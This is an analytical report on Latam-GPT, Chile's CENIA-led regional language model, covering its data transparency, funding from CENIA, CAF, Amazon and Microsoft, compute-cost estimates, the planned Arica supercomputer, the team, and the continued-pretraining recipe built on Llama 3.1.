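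Díaz considers it essential to include cultural and Indigenous data so that public services, and not only ordinary chatbots, can use the model. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that meaningfully representing the region's full diversity "will likely take at least a decade".

### Undisclosed sources and the promised release

In 2025 Interesante called the project's data governance opaque because the project claimed 8 terabytes of training data without detailing the sources. The outlet compared Latam-GPT unfavourably with ALIA, Spain's public language-model project, which had published its sources. Interesante suggested a dataset card, a short standard description of what a dataset contains and where it came from.

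CENIA does not appear to have replied directly. The closest thing to a reply is Díaz's defence of the project in the case study, where Díaz called transparency a key strength and said that Latam-GPT "provides access to the stages and datasets", including the original, filtered and refined versions. That would disclose more than a dataset card. But Díaz was describing how the project was supposed to work, and the corpus was still unavailable when the weights came out.

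The Hugging Face model card from June 2026 listed the corpus as coming "soon", with a placeholder instead of a link. It listed a data catalogue and a technical report in the same way, to cover sources, selection criteria and limitations. It is unclear whether any of the three has appeared since. The best-documented text is the public web subset, which has a proper description and which anyone could have taken from Common Crawl.

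The corpus may be difficult to release. According to the case study, it is meant to be open to researchers, regional developers, universities, public institutions and non-profit organisations. A library that let CENIA train a model on its holdings may not have agreed to let all of these groups download them, and CENIA would then have to renegotiate or leave the text out. CENIA could avoid this problem by publishing a catalogue that lists each source, its owner and the number of tokens it supplied, without the text itself. That would be enough to answer Interesante's complaint.

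## Who paid: CENIA, CAF, Amazon and Microsoft

Most reports put the cost of Latam-GPT at US$550,000, a sum that AFP called "mere" when Chile launched the model in February 2026. The figure seems to cover only cash. Amazon's cloud credits, which are prepaid use of its computers, may have been worth several times as much, and nobody has published a value for staff time on the project.

*LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) reports that the cash consisted of about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from the development bank CAF. The table lists these sums with the other contributions but omits the University of Tarapacá's supercomputer, which the project plans to use for later versions.

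| Contributor | Form | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENIA | Cash, possibly including salaries | About $300,000 | Rivero |
| CAF | Cash | $250,000 | Rivero |
| Amazon | Cloud credits | $2 million, unconfirmed | Interesante |
| Microsoft | Cloud credits | $250,000 | TeleSemana |
| CENIA | A server and network equipment, shared with other research | About $224,000 | CENIA |
| CENIA, the Data Observatory, Amazon, Microsoft and other partners | Staff time | No published value | – |

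The sum of the rows is not the cost of the model, because Microsoft announced its credits after the release and CENIA's equipment is shared with other projects. A cloud company also presumably values credits at its list prices, which are higher than what it spends to provide the computing.

### Where the $550,000 came from

By Rivero's figures, CAF supplied 45 per cent of the cash. Two days after the launch, Euronews gave the same total but wrote that the money came "mainly" from CAF, with the rest from CENIA's own resources and agreements with other institutions. The difference may come from a misreading of AFP's wording, "sourced primarily from" CAF "and CENIA's own resources", in which "primarily" was taken to apply to CAF alone.

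Valverde, however, reported in February 2025 that CENIA had invested $550,000, with CAF's money on top. If that is right and CAF's part was $250,000, the cash would total $800,000. Rivero's version is more likely, because its two parts add up exactly to the total usually reported, and the launch reports also include CAF's money in that total. But Valverde wrote a year earlier than the others, and CENIA has not published a project budget that would settle the matter.

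Valverde's figure of $550,000 dates from February 2025, when the project expected to launch that June, so it was a budget for work still under way. A year later, AFP reported that the model had cost the same amount. The release of the weights slipped to mid-2026, and a project that runs a year late rarely costs exactly what was planned, so Rivero's term for the money, "initial funding", is safer.

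CAF does not appear to have published the amount of its contribution. In its annual report for 2024, CENIA mentioned a formal agreement with CAF but gave no sum or purpose. That agreement may not concern Latam-GPT, since CAF also supported CENIA's index of artificial intelligence in the region. CAF certainly backed Latam-GPT, and it helped to present the model at the launch. Rivero describes the $250,000 as "committed", so CAF may not have paid all of it by then. It is also unclear whether the money was a grant.

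### CENIA's share and its public funding

CENIA's $300,000 is small compared with the money it gets from the state. Chile's research agency, ANID, lists CENIA as one of its "basal" centres in a December 2024 profile, *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA*. Basal centres receive core funding over several years, and CENIA must account to ANID for how it uses the money.

The text of the annual report doesn't give the size of this core, or basal, funding, but it can be estimated. CENIA's technology-transfer team brought in $644,000 from companies and public tenders, which the report puts at more than 27 per cent of basal income. That implies basal income of about $2.4 million, so CENIA's contribution to Latam-GPT would be about an eighth of one year's core funding.

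However, the summary at the front of the same report describes the $644,000 as 27 per cent "of the total", which would make CENIA's whole income $2.4 million and its core funding smaller. The first reading fits the accounts better. CENIA's *Estados de resultados integrales* (2026), a set of income statements, shows that the centre spent 2.9 billion pesos in 2024, or about $3.1 million at 950 pesos to the dollar, close to that year's average. That is well above a total income of $2.4 million.

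CENIA's signed accounts for 2024, *Balance desde enero del 2024 hasta diciembre del 2024* (2025), show 4.75 billion pesos, or about $5 million, credited to an account for ANID's project. That column includes money from earlier years, so the $5 million would be about two years of funding at the $2.4 million a year estimated above. The bank accounts also carry money over from earlier years. The main one closed 2023 with 1.15 billion pesos, according to CENIA's *Balance desde enero del 2023 hasta diciembre del 2023* (2024), and its balance at the end of 2024 works out only if the 2024 column starts from that sum.

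CENIA also reported a loss of 1.06 billion pesos for 2024, probably mostly because of how it records ANID's money. It treats that money as a liability, presumably until it has accounted for the spending, so the money does not appear as income when it arrives. At the end of 2024 the centre still had about 2.3 billion pesos in the bank.

None of the accounts has a line for Latam-GPT, CAF or Amazon. CAF may have paid after 2024, or CENIA may have recorded the payment under service income, which came to 987 million pesos that year, easily enough to include $250,000. Cloud credits would not pass through a bank account. The accounts also list a "Google project" of 676 million pesos, about $710,000, which is more than the reported budget of Latam-GPT. Its purpose is not stated, and Google was not among the backers named at the launch, so there is no good reason to count it as funding for Latam-GPT.

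#### Staff time

CENIA spent about 2 billion pesos on pay and professional fees in 2024, or 69 per cent of its spending. ANID's core funding helps cover these costs. CENIA planned to use that funding in the following period to increase its postdoctoral researchers from four to six and its staff researchers from three to five. Some of these people presumably work on Latam-GPT, but CENIA has not published how many hours they spend on it.

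This makes the $300,000 hard to interpret. It may cover only new expenses, with the salaries of CENIA's permanent staff paid separately, or it may include those salaries, in which case little may have been left for anything else. If, for illustration, a tenth of the 2024 pay and fees went to Latam-GPT, that would be about $210,000 a year. Two years would come to $420,000, which is $120,000 more than the full sum.

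People outside CENIA also worked on the project. Access Partnership put the number of specialists across the region at close to 200, and universities or other partner institutions presumably kept paying many of them. A company repeating the project would have to pay for all this work, so $550,000 wouldn't be enough.

### What the training run should have cost

The computing is easier to estimate than the labour. Continued pretraining on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.26 × 10²³ operations, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. In slides for a 2026 conference in Lima, Florez estimated that this would take six days on 128 Nvidia H200 GPUs and cost $360,000. Training from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take 39 days and cost $1.2 million.

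Six days is too short. To finish in that time, each of the 128 GPUs would have to carry out about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly twice an H200's maximum of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit arithmetic standard for this kind of training. Real training runs are slower still, because the GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Florez's figure probably comes from Nvidia's data sheet, which gives 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the run on 300 billion tokens takes 5.8 days and the run on 2 trillion takes 38.4, which round up to the 6 and 39 days on the slides. But the data sheet's figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that skips calculations when half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern, and a model like Llama doesn't have such a pattern.

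If the GPUs achieve 40 per cent of their real peak, a common assumption for a well-run project, the run takes about 29 days. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 provides a second check. Microsoft's catalogue page gives Meta's total for the model's three sizes as 39.3 million hours on H100 GPUs, which have the same peak speed as the H200. Training 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens each takes about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so Meta's GPUs averaged 31 per cent of their peak. At that rate, Latam-GPT would need 37 days.

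| Assumption | Operations per second per GPU | Days on 128 GPUs | GPU-hours | Hourly price if the run cost $360,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florez's six days | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 6 | 18,000 | $19.50 |
| 40 per cent of peak | 0.40 × 10¹⁵ | 29 | 88,000 | $4.10 |
| Meta's average for Llama 3.1 | 0.31 × 10¹⁵ | 37 | 114,000 | $3.20 |

These are checks on an estimate and do not show how long the team trained the model. The model card on Hugging Face gives no training hours, hardware or cost. Florez also mentions 256 GPUs as an alternative to 128, which would halve the training days without changing the GPU-hours.

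The $360,000 estimate is more plausible than the six-day one. Nearly $20 an hour would be a very high price for one H200, but $3 to $4 is believable. The cost estimate may be roughly right by accident, though, because Florez seems to have used a much higher hourly price. Training from scratch for 39 days on 128 GPUs for $1.2 million works out at $10 per GPU-hour. Continued pretraining needs 15 per cent of the computing, which would cost $180,000 at that price, exactly half of Florez's figure. The team may have priced six days on 256 GPUs, although doubling the GPUs should have halved the time.

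Whether $360,000 is a fair estimate therefore depends on the hourly price. At $4 an hour, a run of 88,000 GPU-hours costs about $350,000. At the $10 implied by the other estimate, it costs about $880,000, more than the project's reported cash budget. Neither figure includes trial runs, failed runs, supervised fine-tuning or text cleaning. The team needed the trial runs to find settings that limited catastrophic forgetting.

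### Amazon's credits and the Data Observatory

CENIA could not have done this training on its own machines. It had bought two servers, named Llaima and Lascar, and in the third year of its development plan it added a Lambda Hyperplane for $184,365. It spent about $40,000 more on a switch and 16 network cards to connect two servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each. The A100 is an older chip, about a third as fast as the H200. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 A100s would need two years for the final run.

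CENIA still used the equipment to train early versions of the model. According to the annual report, the team learned from the new network how to spread one training run over several machines. The engineers needed that skill for any large system they used later.

Amazon provided the large computing system. The first version of Latam-GPT was developed on the company's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to AFP, Euronews and Access Partnership. Amazon also gave technical help. Neither Amazon nor CENIA has published the value of either contribution.

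The only available figure comes from Interesante, which wrote in 2025 that the project was running on "AWS credits worth $2M" but gave no source. The amount is plausible for a project of this size. It would buy 500,000 GPU-hours at $4 an hour, enough for four to six runs like the final one, or 200,000 at $10 an hour, enough for about two. Either would leave room for processing the text and for trials. This is weak evidence for the figure, though, because $1 million would also have been plausible. The $2 million might also be the maximum Amazon offered, and the project might have used only part of it.

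If Interesante is right, Amazon was the largest contributor to the first version, giving almost four times as much as CENIA and CAF together. Even if Amazon gave much less, the $550,000 would understate the model's cost. At Florez's price, the final training run alone could have used two-thirds of that budget. Because Amazon covered the computing, CENIA could spend the cash on people, data and legal work. Claims that the region built a 70-billion-parameter model for half a million dollars leave out the computing, which was the most expensive part.

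The Data Observatory contributed labour. Its head told ECLAC that its staff helped to process the training text on cloud computers, though it is unclear whether Amazon's credits paid for the computers. The organisation has had ties to Amazon from the start, as AWS said on its public-sector blog that it had launched the Data Observatory project with Chile. Access Partnership lists Amazon and the Data Observatory as separate backers, which is reasonable because they did different work, but Latam-GPT's backers were more closely connected than the list suggests.

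### Microsoft's credits

By October 2026 the model was running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. CENIA and Microsoft then signed a two-year memorandum of understanding. In its first phase, Microsoft provides $250,000 in Azure credits, which CENIA can use until February 2027. TEKIOS's *LatamGPT suma el respaldo de Microsoft* (2026) and TeleSemana both report this amount, and TeleSemana specifies that Microsoft is supplying cloud capacity and transferring no money.

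CENIA will use the credits for computing and the model's running costs. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, a research group that works on social and environmental projects, will help draw up a technical plan and take part in projects with universities and research centres linked to CENIA. The two sides also plan case studies in education, public services and health. TeleSemana notes that the memorandum doesn't set the terms on which others may use or alter the model. Meta's licence sets those terms for the weights that CENIA has already released.

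The $250,000 in Azure credits is better suited to running a model than training one. At $4 per GPU-hour, it buys about 62,500 GPU-hours, roughly 70 per cent of what the final training run would need at 40 per cent of peak performance. Spread over the four months from the announcement to the end of February, that would keep about 21 GPUs running continuously. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, almost all the memory of one H200 GPU, so each working copy needs at least two GPUs. The credits could therefore run up to ten copies, which is plenty for pilot projects. Azure's actual prices may differ, and CENIA may have started using the credits before the announcement.

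The memorandum runs until October 2028, but the announced credits end about twenty months before that. Microsoft may add more in a later phase, though it has not publicly committed to a second amount. It is unclear why the model moved to Azure or whether Amazon still provides anything. Amazon's credits may have run out, or CENIA may use both clouds.

### Rented computers and independence

Chile's government presented Latam-GPT as a step towards technological sovereignty, but the team trained it on one American company's computers and now runs it on another's. Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy, raised this problem two days after the launch. It thought global clouds sped up the work and were not necessarily bad, but saw open questions about cost, resilience, portability and long-term independence. Interesante had been harsher the year before, calling Amazon's credits "a stopgap,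 not a strategy".

The dependence on Amazon and Microsoft matters less for the finished model than for future ones. Anyone may download and store the finished model's files, and neither company can take them back. The model also moved from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's Azure within nine months of the launch, so it isn't tied to one provider. A ministry that doesn't want citizens' data on foreign computers can run the model on its own computers if it can afford the GPUs.

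To train a new version, the team would have to find tens of thousands of GPU-hours again, and running a public service costs money every month. Gifts from cloud companies are an unreliable basis for either, because the company decides how much to give, when the credits expire and whether to renew them. A project that depends on donated credits may end up training when a sponsor is willing to pay, which might not be when the region needs a better model.

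Brookings calls AI sovereign when a country or region can steer its own systems to suit its interests, laws and culture. By that definition, AI can run on rented computers and still be sovereign, as long as the region makes the decisions. CENIA chose the text, the training method and the tests, and it holds the weights. Brookings also warns that adapting someone else's model creates "hidden dependencies", because the new model inherits the original's way of splitting text into tokens and some of its cultural biases. Latam-GPT inherits these from Llama, along with Meta's licence, and would still have them if CENIA owned all its computers.

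The project's case for independence is mostly about owning AI models. Florez said in Lima that by 2030 the owners of AI models would capture the productivity gains while "the rest of the world rents it". The same reasoning applies to the computers, which Latam-GPT rents. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director at the launch, emphasized knowledge more. He argued, in remarks to WIRED that Rivero quotes, that Latin Americans have to look after their own needs instead of waiting for foreign companies to ask about them. He compared the region's researchers, who had few chances to work closely with large models, to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner.

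Soto's argument is a good reason to rent computing power now. If CENIA had waited for its own computing centre, its engineers would have had no large model to learn from. Engineers who have trained one model can train the next on any suitable machine, though the argument leaves open who will pay for that next model.

Rivero doubts that the independence will last in any case. Large companies can adapt their existing models to Latin America at very little extra cost, so any lead that Latam-GPT has in regional knowledge may be short. Rivero also recalls a fibre-optic network that the South American union UNASUR announced in 2009 to reduce the continent's reliance on internet routes through the United States. Political disagreements and lack of money kept it from ever being built. Latam-GPT has got further, since people can already download the model. But it faces a similar problem with money,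 because no public budget covers running or retraining it after February 2027.

In the long term, CENIA plans to train later versions at the University of Tarapacá in Arica, in northern Chile. It would then no longer need to rent computers for training, but the GPUs would still come from Nvidia, an American company, and someone would have to pay for electricity, maintenance and replacements.

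## The University of Tarapacá supercomputer

CENIA planned to give Latam-GPT its own computers at a new centre at the University of Tarapacá in Arica, near Chile's border with Peru. The centre does not appear to be running yet. On 6 December 2026, the Chilean radio programme *Congreso Futuro* (Cooperativa, 2026) interviewed David Laroze, a researcher at the university, about what the programme notes call a "project to install" a high-performance computing centre in Arica.

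The notes have only one line on the project, and Laroze may have been discussing a later expansion. But CENIA's use of cloud computers also suggests that the centre isn't ready. CENIA trained the first version of Latam-GPT on Amazon's cloud, and in October 2026 it accepted Microsoft credits that will partly pay for running the finished model. With the 96 GPUs planned for Arica, CENIA could have run 48 copies of the model without any credits. There is no evidence that CENIA has trained any version of Latam-GPT in Arica, or that anyone else is using the new machine.

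### Who pays, owns and decides

In its annual report for 2024, CENIA lists the University of Tarapacá among the universities it signed cooperation agreements with, and describes the computing centre as a joint project. It does not say whether the agreement covers the centre, and the text of the agreement does not appear to be public. The evidence on who pays for, owns and operates the machine is therefore indirect.

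The university is probably the owner. On 29 February 2024 it invited bids for "a cluster of cognitive computing servers", with a deadline of 1 April, according to Open Opps' *Chile* (2024), a tender notice on the British government's export website. The notice gives no value and mentions neither CENIA nor Latam-GPT, so the university may have wanted the servers for something else. But the timing fits Latam-GPT, which CENIA had started four months earlier, and by March 2025 CENIA was describing the centre as under construction.

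CENIA put the investment in the centre at $10 million, more than three times its total spending in 2024, so it could hardly have paid for the centre itself. Digital Watch's *Latam-GPT signals new AI ambition in Latin America* mentions "millions of dollars in regional funding", which could mean money from Latin America or from the regional government in Arica, which would be a natural source for a state university there.

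CENIA seems to contribute expertise. In its annual report, CENIA calls its experience of training on several linked servers essential to the collaboration with the university. The two institutions also taught a diploma course together from September 2024 to May 2025. Probably the university buys and houses the machine and CENIA helps people use it, but it is unclear who would employ the engineers who keep it running.

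It is also unclear who would allocate computing time. CENIA did propose a rule for a smaller cluster in Santiago, in an application to the research agency ANID. *Foundational Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (FAIRR)*, which Devia Manriquez (2025) submitted as lead researcher, would give 80 per cent of the hours to CENIA and the institutions supporting the project, and the rest to outside researchers. The University of Tarapacá is one of the supporting institutions, with Laroze as its associate researcher.

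If the university applied a similar rule in Arica, its own researchers would presumably have priority, and CENIA would need a guaranteed share. This is a sensitive issue because training a large model can occupy every GPU for more than a month and leave other users waiting.

### A smaller machine than first planned

In March 2025 CENIA expected about 25 servers with a total of 200 Nvidia H100 GPUs. By September 2025 the design had shrunk to 12 servers with eight H200s each, or 96 GPUs in all, according to AI News. No public explanation has turned up, though cost is an obvious possibility.

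The smaller design has 52 per cent less calculating speed, because the two chips have the same peak speed. Total memory falls only from 16,000 gigabytes to about 13,500, since each H200 has 141 gigabytes and each H100 has 80.

A computer's memory limits the size of the model it can train. During training, the computer stores the parameters, the corrections it is about to make to them, and running averages of earlier corrections. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. One node in the new design has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves almost no memory for the text being processed, so CENIA would have to divide the work between at least two nodes connected by a fast network.

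CENIA also expected the centre to produce models with more than 100 billion parameters. (The Spanish text has "100 billones", literally 100 trillion, which must be a slip influenced by English.) A 100-billion-parameter model would need about 1,600 gigabytes, so the reduced design could still train one, but more slowly.

### What the cost figures cover

Published costs for the centre are $4.5 million, about $5 million and $10 million. These can be checked against a quotation in the FAIRR application for three Lenovo servers of the same type, each with eight H200s. Devia Manriquez gives the net cost as 815 million pesos, or about $860,000 at 950 pesos to the dollar. That is $286,000 per server, including two maintenance visits a year for three years.

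| Design | Servers before tax | Servers with 19% VAT |
|---|---|---|
| 12 servers, 96 H200s | $3.4 million | $4.1 million |
| 25 servers, priced as if they held H200s | $7.2 million | $8.5 million |

The two lower figures most likely cover the equipment for the 12-server design. After tax, $4.5 million would leave about $400,000 for the network and storage, and $5 million would leave $900,000. The two figures may be the same budget, rounded differently.

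The $10 million fits the earlier design, since it would pay for 25 servers and leave $1.5 million for the network, storage and perhaps some building work. H100 servers should have been somewhat cheaper than the table assumes, which would leave more. If the $10 million still applies to the 12-server design, it must cover the whole centre, with more than half spent on things other than servers. That is possible for a new building with its own cooling and electrical equipment. The Santiago cluster needed no such work because it was to go into an existing university building.

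Alternatively, the total may still be $10 million, with the university paying about half. That would explain the $5 million, but it would require a second large funder, and none has been named. A smaller order of servers is a simpler explanation.

### Electricity

CENIA's description of the centre does not cover the power supply, but the centre might need about 150 kilowatts. Each H200 in the Lenovo quotation draws up to 700 watts, so all 96 draw up to 67 kilowatts. Processors, fans and network cards bring a server of this type to around 10 kilowatts, or 120 for all twelve, and cooling would account for the rest.

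Running at that level all year would take 1.3 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $200,000 a year, close to what CENIA paid for its last server. Solar power is an attractive option because Arica lies on the edge of the Atacama Desert, one of the sunniest places in the world. But a training run continues day and night, so solar panels would need batteries or a grid connection.

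### The delays

The promised dates have slipped repeatedly:

- **June 2025:** Energy Magazine reported that Latam-GPT would launch this month, with its data stored and analysed at the university's supercomputing centre.
- **First half of 2026:** By the launch in February 2026, this was the expected installation date.
- **December 2026:** Cooperativa's programme notes still described a project to install the centre.

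Digital Watch correctly reports that Latam-GPT used Amazon's cloud first and that the Arica centre is for future work. The centre was an important part of the plan, but some accounts give the impression that it was already part of the work. Intelligent CIO LATAM called it "one of the fundamental pillars" of Latam-GPT's development, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the first model was trained there.

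The confusion may have started because the university already had some kind of supercomputing centre. Energy Magazine mentions both an existing centre and new infrastructure under construction for large AI models. The older centre could have contributed to the first version by storing or processing some of the project's text, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The delay also makes the planned machine less attractive. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023 and has since brought out faster chips. If the university has not yet bought the servers, it may do better to change the design again. If it has, they are losing part of their useful life while there is no site to install them in.

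### What 96 GPUs could do

The Arica machine would need about 38 days to repeat Latam-GPT's continued pretraining on 300 billion tokens, under the same assumptions as the cloud estimate, including that GPUs reach 40 per cent of their peak speed. It would need about 49 days at the lower efficiency that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. The table compares the machines at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Machine | GPUs | Time for 300 billion tokens |
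|---|---|---|
| Arica, 2025 plan | 200 H100s | 18 days |
| Cloud estimate | 128 H200s | 29 days |
| Arica, reduced plan | 96 H200s | 38 days |
| FAIRR, Santiago | 24 H200s | 154 days |
| CENIA's linked servers | 16 A100s | About 2 years |

The reduced machine is therefore large enough to train another Latam-GPT of the same size. But training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take about 256 days without interruptions, and few universities would give one project the whole machine for that long. Even with the Arica centre, CENIA would probably still have to start from another organisation's model.

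Whether the machine saves money depends on how much people use it. The FAIRR application assumes 7,776 hours of operation a year, which leaves about 40 days for maintenance and other stoppages. On that schedule, 96 GPUs provide around 746,000 GPU-hours a year. Renting the same time in the cloud at $4 an hour would cost about $3 million, so a $5 million machine would pay for itself in less than two years, not counting electricity and staff.

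Latam-GPT alone would fall far short of that level of use. Its final training run would use only about 12 per cent of a year's capacity, and even with several trial runs, the machine would be idle for much of the year. The centre makes financial sense only if many other researchers use it, which is also why the missing rule on computing time matters so much.

### Other machines in Chile

Two other planned clusters are easy to confuse with the one in Arica, because CENIA and the University of Tarapacá are involved in all three. One is FAIRR, the 24-GPU cluster that CENIA applied for funding for in March 2025. CENIA would install it on a campus of the Pontifical Catholic University in Santiago, with help from both universities. It is unclear whether ANID approved the application.

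The other is SCAI-Lab, an AI supercomputing laboratory at the University of Chile, also in Santiago. According to Inria Chile, the Chilean branch of France's national computing institute, the state is providing "$7 billion" for it. The dollar sign must mean Chilean pesos, so the sum is about US$7.4 million. The laboratory will provide computing power for training and running large models, and its consortium includes CENIA and the University of Tarapacá.

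CENIA could also train a later Latam-GPT at SCAI-Lab. This weakens the case for waiting for Arica, since a project that needs a few weeks of computing could use whichever machine is ready first. For the University of Tarapacá, however, a laboratory 2,000 kilometres away by road is a poor substitute for a centre that would bring equipment and technical jobs to the far north.

### Chile's share of the region's GPUs

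Chile has 2.1 per cent of Latin America's GPUs, according to the 2026 edition of CENIA and ECLAC's regional AI index. That is less than its share of the region's people (about 3 per cent) or economic output (roughly 5 per cent). *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (Nogales, 2026) reported that Chile still came first overall in the index, with 71.4 points.

The Arica machine would raise that share only slightly. If, as an illustration, Chile has 500 of the GPUs counted in the index, the region has about 23,800, and another 96 in Arica would raise Chile's share from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent. If Chile has 2,000, its share would rise to 2.2 per cent. A national share also doesn't show who can use the hardware, and 96 GPUs open to universities may do more for Chilean research than a larger number in a company's data centre.

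The machine is tiny compared with those of the leading companies. On the FAIRR schedule, the Arica centre would need more than 50 years to provide the GPU-hours that Meta used to train the three sizes of Llama 3.1.

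## How the model was built and by whom

People affiliated with CENIA led almost all the technical work on Latam-GPT. Most outside technical help came from the Data Observatory, also Chilean, and from Amazon. Partners in other countries supplied text and advice, but there is little evidence that they did much of the engineering.

### The teams

ECLAC's case study from autumn 2025 describes three main teams, which worked on data, training and ethics. It also names people in charge of legal advice and of the benchmarks used to test what the model knows.

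| Work | Lead | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Álvaro Soto | CENIA, director at the time |
| Data and partnerships | Alexandra García | CENIA, project specialist |
| Pretraining | Omar Florez | CENIA |
| Fine-tuning | None named | Same team as pretraining |
| Benchmarks | Marcelo Mendoza | CENIA, principal researcher |
| Ethics | Gabriela Arriagada | CENIA, associate researcher |
| Legal advice | Patricia Díaz | Datysoc, Uruguay |

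Someone with a CENIA title isn't necessarily employed there. CENIA's annual report for 2024 lists its principal and associate researchers separately from its five "researchers of the Centre". In Chilean centres of this kind, principal and associate researchers are usually university academics, so Mendoza and Arriagada may well have worked on Latam-GPT while holding university posts.

Florez is Peruvian and built a career in the United States. UCSP's *Omar U. Florez*, a speaker profile from a university in Arequipa, lists a doctorate from Utah State University and research jobs at Twitter, IBM, Intel and Capital One. At Twitter, Florez helped build the company's first multilingual language model, according to Nerdearla's *Omar Florez*, a profile for an April 2026 technology conference in Chile. Both profiles give CENIA as the current affiliation, but neither gives a work location.

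Besides processing text, the Data Observatory helped the engineers spread the training over many GPUs, one of the project's major technical challenges. ECLAC describes this support as essential. Rodrigo Roa, who heads the Data Observatory, described the task as turning a theoretical design into a working system.

The other engineers are much harder to identify. The Hugging Face model card names the author only as "LatamGPT Team", and the project has not published what its many volunteers did. The nearest thing to a staff list is the project's Hugging Face group, which had 14 member accounts in mid-2026. The members include Florez and Clemente Henriquez, who also belongs to the groups of CENIA and the University of Chile's computing department, according to Hugging Face's *Clemente Henriquez*.

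At least one member worked outside Latin America. María Grandury was at the Polytechnic University of Madrid and SomosNLP, a Spanish-speaking community of language-technology researchers, when Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues published *La Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of language models for the varieties of Spanish and the languages of Spain and Latin America. Experience with that ranking would be useful for evaluating Latam-GPT. However, membership of the group shows only that someone had access to it, not how much work they did, if any.

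SIMG, a research group outside CENIA, has announced a collaboration on efficient training. SIMG specialises in LoRA, a method that keeps a model's existing parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, which takes far less memory. The announcement lists aims such as exchanging knowledge, so it is weak evidence that SIMG helped to build the released model.

No published figure shows how much of the engineering was done by people outside Chile. Judging by the named roles, it was probably a minority, with Florez the most important possible exception.

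The main training run most likely took place in the United States, under the direction of a team based largely in Chile. ECLAC reported that the team trained the model on Amazon's H200 GPUs and that Amazon's servers were in the United States. Smaller centres in Santiago and the Data Observatory handled some of the computing. On its Latam-GPT page at Hugging Face, however, the project claims to have completed every stage of development within Latin America. In an early version of the outside test, vgaraujov accepted this claim for the training, but not for Meta's original parameters.

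### Why the team started from Llama

The team could have trained a new model on 2 trillion tokens or continued training Llama 3.1 70B on 300 billion. Continuing took 15 per cent of the computing a new model would have needed, and the limited supply of regional text was an equally good reason to choose it.

The larger number comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict how good a model will be from its size, the amount of training text and the computing used. Florez based the estimate on the best known of these, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.4 trillion tokens, and 2 trillion leaves some margin. The regional corpus alone would have provided about four tokens per parameter.

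CENIA had enough text for the longer run, since García counted 4.5 trillion tokens, including web pages. But partner institutions had supplied only 200 billion of them, at most a tenth of the text needed for a 2-trillion-token run. Most of the rest would have been the kind of web text Meta had already used, and Meta had used over seven times as much text in total. A new model would probably have been worse than Llama at most things and had its regional material diluted by the web text.

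Florez also showed the cost of a much larger model the size of China's DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it would have taken 14 months on 256 H200s and cost $13 million, much more than the project could afford.

Starting from Llama has a lasting disadvantage, which vgaraujov calls inheriting the base model's "ceiling". Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and by the time Latam-GPT came out, newer models less than half its size were better at general reasoning. This is a good reason to choose a newer base next time, but a weaker reason to train from scratch, because a new model trained on 2 trillion tokens would probably have had an even lower ceiling.

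The team chose the base version of Llama, which only continues text, over Meta's "Instruct" version, which can already hold a conversation. This is common practice, since continued pretraining would probably have damaged the conversational training. The team itself therefore had to teach the model to follow instructions.

### The two phases of continued pretraining

Under the two-part plan, the model trains on the 300 billion tokens once. The first 240 billion, a general blend, gradually shift it towards Latin American vocabulary and subjects. The last 60 billion are cleaner text and facts written as questions and answers.

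The order matters because later text can overwrite what a model has learned from earlier text. Putting the best material last protects it. Questions and answers also give the model practice at retrieving a fact when asked, which is different from continuing an encyclopedia article that contains it.

Training adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text, and each adjustment is one step. Florez divides Meta's 15 trillion tokens into 3.75 million steps of 4 million tokens each. With batches of that size, the general blend would take 60,000 steps and the second blend 15,000.

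The learning rate controls how much the parameters change at each step. In Florez's plan it falls along a smooth curve to zero, so the changes are smallest on the best text, which comes last.

The recipe closely resembles the one in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, a 2024 paper by Nvidia researchers, which also moves from a general blend to a question-and-answer blend. Florez's outline includes the phrase "Reuse, do not re-train". The slides list gains of 9 to 16 per cent on general tests from continued pretraining, but the team's own trial produced a loss. The link to the Nvidia paper probably explains the difference, since the gains look like results from elsewhere.

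The final run may not have followed the plan exactly. LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 contains 297 billion tokens, which fits the plan well, but the team has not published the final proportions. Florez also proposed ordering the text by perplexity, and Hugging Face's *Omar Florez*, a record of Florez's activity on the site, shows that Florez personally updated Wayra, the small model that measures perplexity. This makes a link between Wayra and the pretraining work more likely, but it doesn't show that the final run used Wayra.

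### Running the training on many GPUs

A 70-billion-parameter model is too large to train on one GPU, so the team had to divide both the model and the text across several. Florez described combining two methods to do this.

Within a server, eight GPUs split the calculations for each layer of the model, a method called tensor parallelism, and combine their results before moving to the next layer. This requires constant communication, which is practical inside a server because its GPUs can exchange 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 50–100 gigabytes per second between servers.

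The team used fully sharded data parallelism across servers. Different groups of GPUs process different passages, and each group stores only a share of the parameters and other numbers needed for training. The groups fetch the missing parts as needed and combine their corrections after each batch. This saves memory but increases traffic on the slower links between servers, so a badly organised run can leave expensive GPUs waiting for data.

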